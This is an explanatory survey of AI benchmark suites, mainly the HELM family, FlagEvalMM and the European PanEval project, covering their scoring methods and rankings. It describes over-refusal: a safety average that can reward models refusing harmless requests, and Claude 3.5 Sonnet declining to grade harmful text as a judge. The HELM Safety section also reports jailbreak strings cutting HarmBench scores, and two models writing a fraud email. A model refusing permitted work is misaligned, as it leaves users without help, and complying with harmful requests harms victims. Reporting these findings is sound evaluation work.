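Liang and colleagues ranked models overall by mean win rate because they thought it dubious to average different metrics, such as BLEU and exact match. GPT-4 came first among 31 models, but other models led on several scenarios. Yi-34B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was best on NarrativeQA, and Llama 2 70B was best at answering Google queries without being given a passage to read.

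GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions. Models built as assistants tend to put a short answer inside a friendly sentence, which an automatic scorer may reject. The team added a firmer instruction to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, but still took points off for correct answers in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format. That is reasonable for a company building such a program, but it makes the ranking a poor guide for someone who wants to ask a chatbot questions.

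### HELM Safety: risks on their own leaderboard

HELM Safety followed in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, wanted to standardise a field in which developers picked their own tests. They cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety runs five tests on 24 models:

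| Test | What the model has to do | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answer questions without relying on stereotypes | 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuse plainly dangerous requests | 100 |
| HarmBench | Refuse harmful requests, such as for a fraudulent email | 321 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Stay harmless when people or programs try to provoke it | 38,961 |
| XSTest | Refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that sound similar | 450 |

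The five benchmarks cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. HELM scores BBQ by accuracy. For the other four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge each answer, and HELM averages their scores. The overall score is the mean of the five results, on a scale from 0 to 1. HELM had therefore already replaced mean win rate here, though Kaiyom and colleagues don't explain why.

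This average favours cautious models. XSTest includes harmless questions that a model should answer, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer, but it is only one of the five tests, so a score of zero on it would lower the mean by just 0.2. A model that refused every harmful request in the other tests and every harmless one in XSTest could still rank well.

GPT-4o and Llama were chosen as judges partly because they would reliably grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall safety score, but it often refused to grade such text. On the HarmBench answers of DBRX, a Databricks model, it returned a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o and 99.8% for Llama. Both judges were also among the models being ranked. Using two judges limits the effect if either favours its own answers, but doesn't remove it.

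In a separate comparison of nine models, Kaiyom and colleagues added strings of text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Scores on HarmBench fell by 26% on average, and the order changed:

| Model | HarmBench | With added attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 (1st) | 0.879 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 (2nd) | 0.625 (4th) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 (3rd) | 0.602 (6th) |
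| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 (4th) | 0.765 (2nd) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 (6th) | 0.630 (3rd) |

HELM Lite had dropped altered questions, such as ordinary questions with typos added, because they barely changed the ranking. Deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards evidently have a larger effect.

Kaiyom and colleagues warn that HELM Safety can't be used to certify a model as safe, because it covers too few risks and tests each too thinly. The best models also scored close to the maximum on some tests. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both complied when the easiest of the five tests asked for an email persuading strangers to hand over their money.

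### HELM Capabilities: one test for each capability

By early 2025 some of HELM Lite's tests had become too easy. In March 2025 Stanford CRFM (2025) introduced HELM Capabilities, which measures five capabilities with one newer test each. The team chose tests that the best models had not yet mastered, and also considered how recent, clear and widely used each test was.

| Capability | Test | Questions used | How HELM marks the answers |
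|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | Share of correct choices |
| Reasoning | GPQA | 448 | Share of correct choices |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 541 | A program checks each instruction |
| Dialogue | WildBench | 1,000 | Three models score the answer against a checklist |
| Mathematical reasoning | Omni-MATH | 1,000 | Three models compare it with the correct answer |

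An IFEval item might ask for a summary of more than 300 words without any commas, which a program can easily check. Omni-MATH contains Olympiad-level math problems.

HELM had become similar to the lite version of CUGE, which also has one dataset per capability, and it had the same weakness that each capability score depends on a single dataset. Its "reasoning" score is the score on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, which OpenCompass classifies as a test of knowledge.

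The team became more lenient about format than it had been for HELM Lite. Models were supposed to end their GPQA answers with a set sentence, but some put it in bold or in mathematical notation, and the standard scoring program missed these answers. The team changed the program to accept them. It also replaced Omni-MATH's official judge instructions, which led judges to make up content when a wrong answer was very long.

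Of the 22 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.674) and DeepSeek v3 (0.665). Gemini's lead came mainly from Omni-MATH. Claude scored highest on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, DeepSeek on WildBench, and Writer's Palmyra X 004 on IFEval. A lead of 0.005 is too small to mean much with this number of questions. Much stronger models have since appeared.

Independent tests under fixed conditions are useful because a model's score on the same benchmark can vary widely between leaderboards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 55.3% on MMLU-Pro in HELM and 51.4% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but 71.6% on MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard. A reader who compared one model's HELM score with another model's score from elsewhere could easily misjudge which model was better.

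### From mean win rate to mean score

Stanford CRFM ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate in HELM Capabilities because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list, and because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. Both objections apply to the examples that the IBM team and others had studied in HELM's earlier rankings.

HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025, allows a direct comparison of the two methods because Stanford published every score. It tests 11 models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. In two tasks, the model answers a question using passages hidden among many irrelevant ones. The other tasks are answering questions about a novel, summarising a novel, and finding and repeating a particular text from a long conversation. The table shows the top five models, with mean win rates recalculated from the published scores and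 a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Rank by mean score | Mean win rate | Rank by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, two of them by less than one point, while GPT-4.1 mini wins the other two by four and nine points. Mean win rate counts all five results equally, regardless of margin, which supports Stanford's second objection.

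The mean score has its own problem, which had led the team to avoid it in HELM Lite. The 11 models' ROUGE scores for summarisation range only from 11.0 to 17.6, while their scores on the harder of the two passage tasks range from 35 to 70, so summarisation hardly affects the result. Llama 4 Scout had the highest ROUGE score but still came eighth overall, and leaving summarisation out would not change the order of the 11 models.

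HELM Capabilities is less exposed to this because four of its five metrics are shares of correct answers. The fifth, WildBench's score from 1 to 10, is rescaled as (score − 1)/9, so 8.2 becomes 0.80. All five metrics then run from 0 to 1, but the gaps between models can still be larger on mathematics than on dialogue, or the reverse.

The difference between second and fifth place matters little, because each task has only 100 questions and chance alone could produce a gap of 0.011. The long-text leaderboard also ranked models much as HELM Capabilities did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it added less information than one might expect. This agrees with the studies that found one general factor behind most benchmark scores.

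### Capability layers in VHELM and MedHELM

*VHELM*, the version of HELM for models that accept images, had brought back a layer of named headings even earlier. It sorts 21 datasets under nine "aspects": visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. The list combines capabilities like those in CUGE with qualities that HELM had treated as metrics.

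A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, serves four of the nine aspects:

| Version of A-OKVQA | Aspect |
|---|---|
| Original English questions | Knowledge |
| Questions with African American English words | Fairness |
| Questions in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish or Swahili | Multilinguality |
| Questions with typos | Robustness |

This is an efficient way to fill the grid, and it isolates the effect of each change. For instance, the average score was 64.8% in Spanish and 57.0% in Swahili. But the four aspects are not independent, because a model that doesn't know what a photograph shows will lose points on all of them. The VHELM team also concedes that African American English could count as a test of either fairness or robustness.

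Coverage is also uneven. Reasoning and fairness have five datasets each, while bias, toxicity and safety have one each. The bias dataset asks, for example, whether a person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the right answer is that this is unclear. Claude 3 Haiku gave the right answer 8.0% of the time and the larger Claude 3 Opus 58.7%. The gap between small and large models was much narrower on other aspects.

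The safety aspect shows that win rates can mislead when nearly every model passes a test. No model gave toxic answers more than 0.3% of the time, and most scored zero. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored zero, yet the paper says its safety performance leaves "much to be desired". This is probably because ties don't count as wins, so a model with a perfect result can have a low win rate.

MedHELM, the HELM family's medical suite, sorts its tasks into categories that clinicians reviewed. This is a better basis for headings than a list made by computer scientists alone, because clinicians can judge whether a category matches their work. But their review can't show that the scores within a category belong together. That takes the kind of correlation study that researchers have run on HELM's general tests.

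### HELM Arabic and the end of active development

Stanford built HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI and released it in December 2025. It ranks models by their mean score on seven existing benchmarks, including school exams written in Arabic, a human translation of MMLU and a safety test for the Arab region. The multiple-choice questions label their options with Arabic letters. Models with an optional reasoning mode ran with it turned off, and the leaderboard excludes models that always reason before answering.

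Arabic.AI's LLM-X came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. As with CUGE and FlagEval, an organisation that helped make the ranking also had a model in it. HELM publishes all its prompts and answers, so outsiders can at least check the results.

In a correction dated 3 June 2026, Stanford CRFM reported that a bug had left out the passages that some questions in two of the seven benchmarks referred to. Fixing the bug changed some scores slightly.

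HELM is no longer under active development. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026 as time permits. They still accept fixes for serious bugs and additions of widely used models and tests, but the software will get no new features. The code and existing leaderboards stay online. Anyone can still run a new model through HELM, but no new results will be added to the official leaderboards.

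The software will probably work for some time, but Stanford CRFM warns that individual tests and models may stop working when the outside companies' services they depend on change. Tests that use other models as judges seem especially vulnerable. If OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that helps mark HELM Safety and WildBench, nobody could reproduce those scores exactly.

HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores, so someone who runs a new model on all five of its tests can compare the model's mean directly with the published ones. On HELM Lite, they would have to recalculate every model's win rate.

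### FlagEvalMM: separating answers from marks

While HELM was splitting up, BAAI extended FlagEval to images and video. *FlagEvalMM* describes software for testing models on answering questions about images, generating images or videos from text prompts, and matching images with text. The BAAI team found VHELM hard to extend and criticised it for relying mainly on companies' APIs, with limited support for open models.

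FlagEvalMM runs as two separate programs, which may be on different machines. The evaluation server holds the data and the scoring rules. The model runner operates the model being tested. A test proceeds as follows:

1. The runner asks the server which tasks are available and fetches the settings for one of them.
2. It requests the items one at a time. Each contains a prompt, an identifier and, where needed, an image.
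3. The model answers, and the runner stores the answer so that an identical request later costs nothing.
4. The runner sends the answers back, and the server marks them.

Earlier tools usually did all this in one program. That became awkward as scoring grew more complicated, because a judge model may need different software from the model it judges, and the two compete for the same processors. Separating them also lets a tester add a new model without changing the scoring code.

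BAAI reports five capabilities for models that answer questions about images: general knowledge, mathematics, charts, visual perception, and reading text in images. A dataset can count towards more than one capability. The paper gives results for 12 leading models, five of which appear here. Lower ranks are better.

| Model | Overall average rank | English | Chinese | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
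| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.9 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The separate English and Chinese ranks are the most useful part because they show differences that the overall rank doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B in English but fell far behind it in Chinese. The overall figures fit an average of five English rankings and two Chinese ones, which gives English about 71% of the weight. If both languages counted equally, Claude would have an average rank of 8.9, the same as GPT-4o.

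Average rank is equivalent to mean win rate and has the same drawbacks. BAAI was therefore using a relative ranking in the same year that Stanford abandoned that approach in HELM Capabilities.

To evaluate image generators, BAAI had three human raters score each picture for how well it matched the prompt, how realistic and attractive it was, and whether it was safe. Tencent's Hunyuan-Image had the highest weighted average. Automatic metrics agreed only partly with the raters, with a correlation of 0.76 for matching the prompt and 0.59 for attractiveness.

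Human ratings and automatic scores seem to match even less closely for the best models. For the nine generators whose scores the paper lists, the correlation between the two on how well images match the prompt is about 0.31. Hunyuan-Image ranked fourth with human raters on this aspect and last on the automatic metric. Automatic metrics may be good enough to separate poor generators from good ones, but BAAI had good reason to keep paying people to compare the best.

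### Debates and an arena

BAAI has also added tests that don't use a fixed set of questions. The Eclipse Foundation lists two of them, FlagEval-Debate and FlagEval-Arena, among BAAI's earlier work. In FlagEval-Debate, models debate in several languages, and BAAI describes it as the first evaluation of its kind. FlagEval-Arena covered 21 language models and 33 models that also handle images or other media. Arenas usually rank models by users' votes, as SuperCLUE's website did.

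Both are harder to contaminate than a public exam, because a developer can't train on a debate before it takes place. But they are hard to place on FlagEval's three axes, because a model may win a debate through knowledge, reasoning or style, and the result doesn't isolate one capability. The score also depends on the opponent, as in other relative rankings, but the problem is worse here because a different opponent also changes the model's own answers.

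### PanEval: FlagEval for Europe

PanEval is an attempt to turn FlagEval into a shared European project. BAAI and the Eclipse Foundation signed an agreement at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 27 March 2026, according to the APP news agency report *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe*. The project keeps FlagEval's axes of capability, task and metric, and plans to cover language, images, speech and combinations of these.

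FlagEval's capability and task axes have become less distinct. BAAI had counted five tasks and listed task-solving as a capability. The Eclipse Foundation counts more than 40 "evaluation tasks", including task-solving, coding and factuality. Coding and factuality look more like things to measure than types of test. A user who wanted to combine any capability with any task would first need to know which list each item belongs to.

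PanEval applies its safety and robustness dimension to every type of model, an idea similar to the one behind HELM's original grid.

The main reason for a European version is regulation. The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. PanEval's organisers say that no existing open-source framework covers both AI safety and cybersecurity, fits the EU's procedures for assessing products, and is independent of any one vendor. The Eclipse Foundation presents PanEval as a way to support compliance with the AI Act.

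The project defines its scope more cautiously, excluding legal certification and describing PanEval as a tool that does not give legal advice. A company could include PanEval results in its technical documentation, but a good score would not prove that its model is legal. Some of the datasets also have a licence that forbids commercial use, which could be a problem for the businesses the project wants to attract.

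Progress was slow at first. The project passed its creation review on 6 May 2026, and a Eclipse Foundation page showed no activity in its code repositories later that month. In June the project page listed no releases. The proposal had set out this schedule, without hard deadlines:

| Time after approval | Plan | Date if counted from 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Move FlagEval's code to Eclipse | By early June 2026 |
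| Months 3 to 6 | Version 1.0, for language models | About August to November 2026 |
| Months 7 to 9 | Version 2.0, with an arena, robotics and image tests | About December 2026 to February 2027 |
| Months 10 to 15 | Version 3.0, with tests of AI agents; start on EU compliance tools | About March to August 2027 |

Version 1.0 should therefore have appeared by December 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. Work on the compliance tools would begin only in 2027, months after the August 2026 date that the organisers had used to argue for urgency.

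The Eclipse Foundation says that no single organisation controls PanEval. The foundation manages the project's code and trademarks, anyone can contribute, and the licence allows others to inspect and copy the code. The foundation also says that PanEval has an independent codebase, so European developers can change it without following FlagEval. Under the proposal, however, the project would start by moving FlagEval's existing code to Eclipse. Both can be true if PanEval begins as a copy and then develops separately, but it will be independent in practice only once people outside BAAI have done a good part of the work.

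The leaderboard is a bigger obstacle to neutrality than the code. The Eclipse Foundation page that calls PanEval "vendor-neutral" also includes an open leaderboard and evaluation platform in the project's scope, and the address it gives is BAAI's FlagEval site. BAAI also develops models, so it could be running the tests, publishing the ranking and competing in it. Whoever operates the platform decides in practice which models to test and when, and could see the prompts and answers of European companies that use it. Open code would let outsiders check the scoring formula, but not these decisions. European organisations could remove much of the doubt by running PanEval on their own servers and publishing the results, including any that differ from BAAI's.
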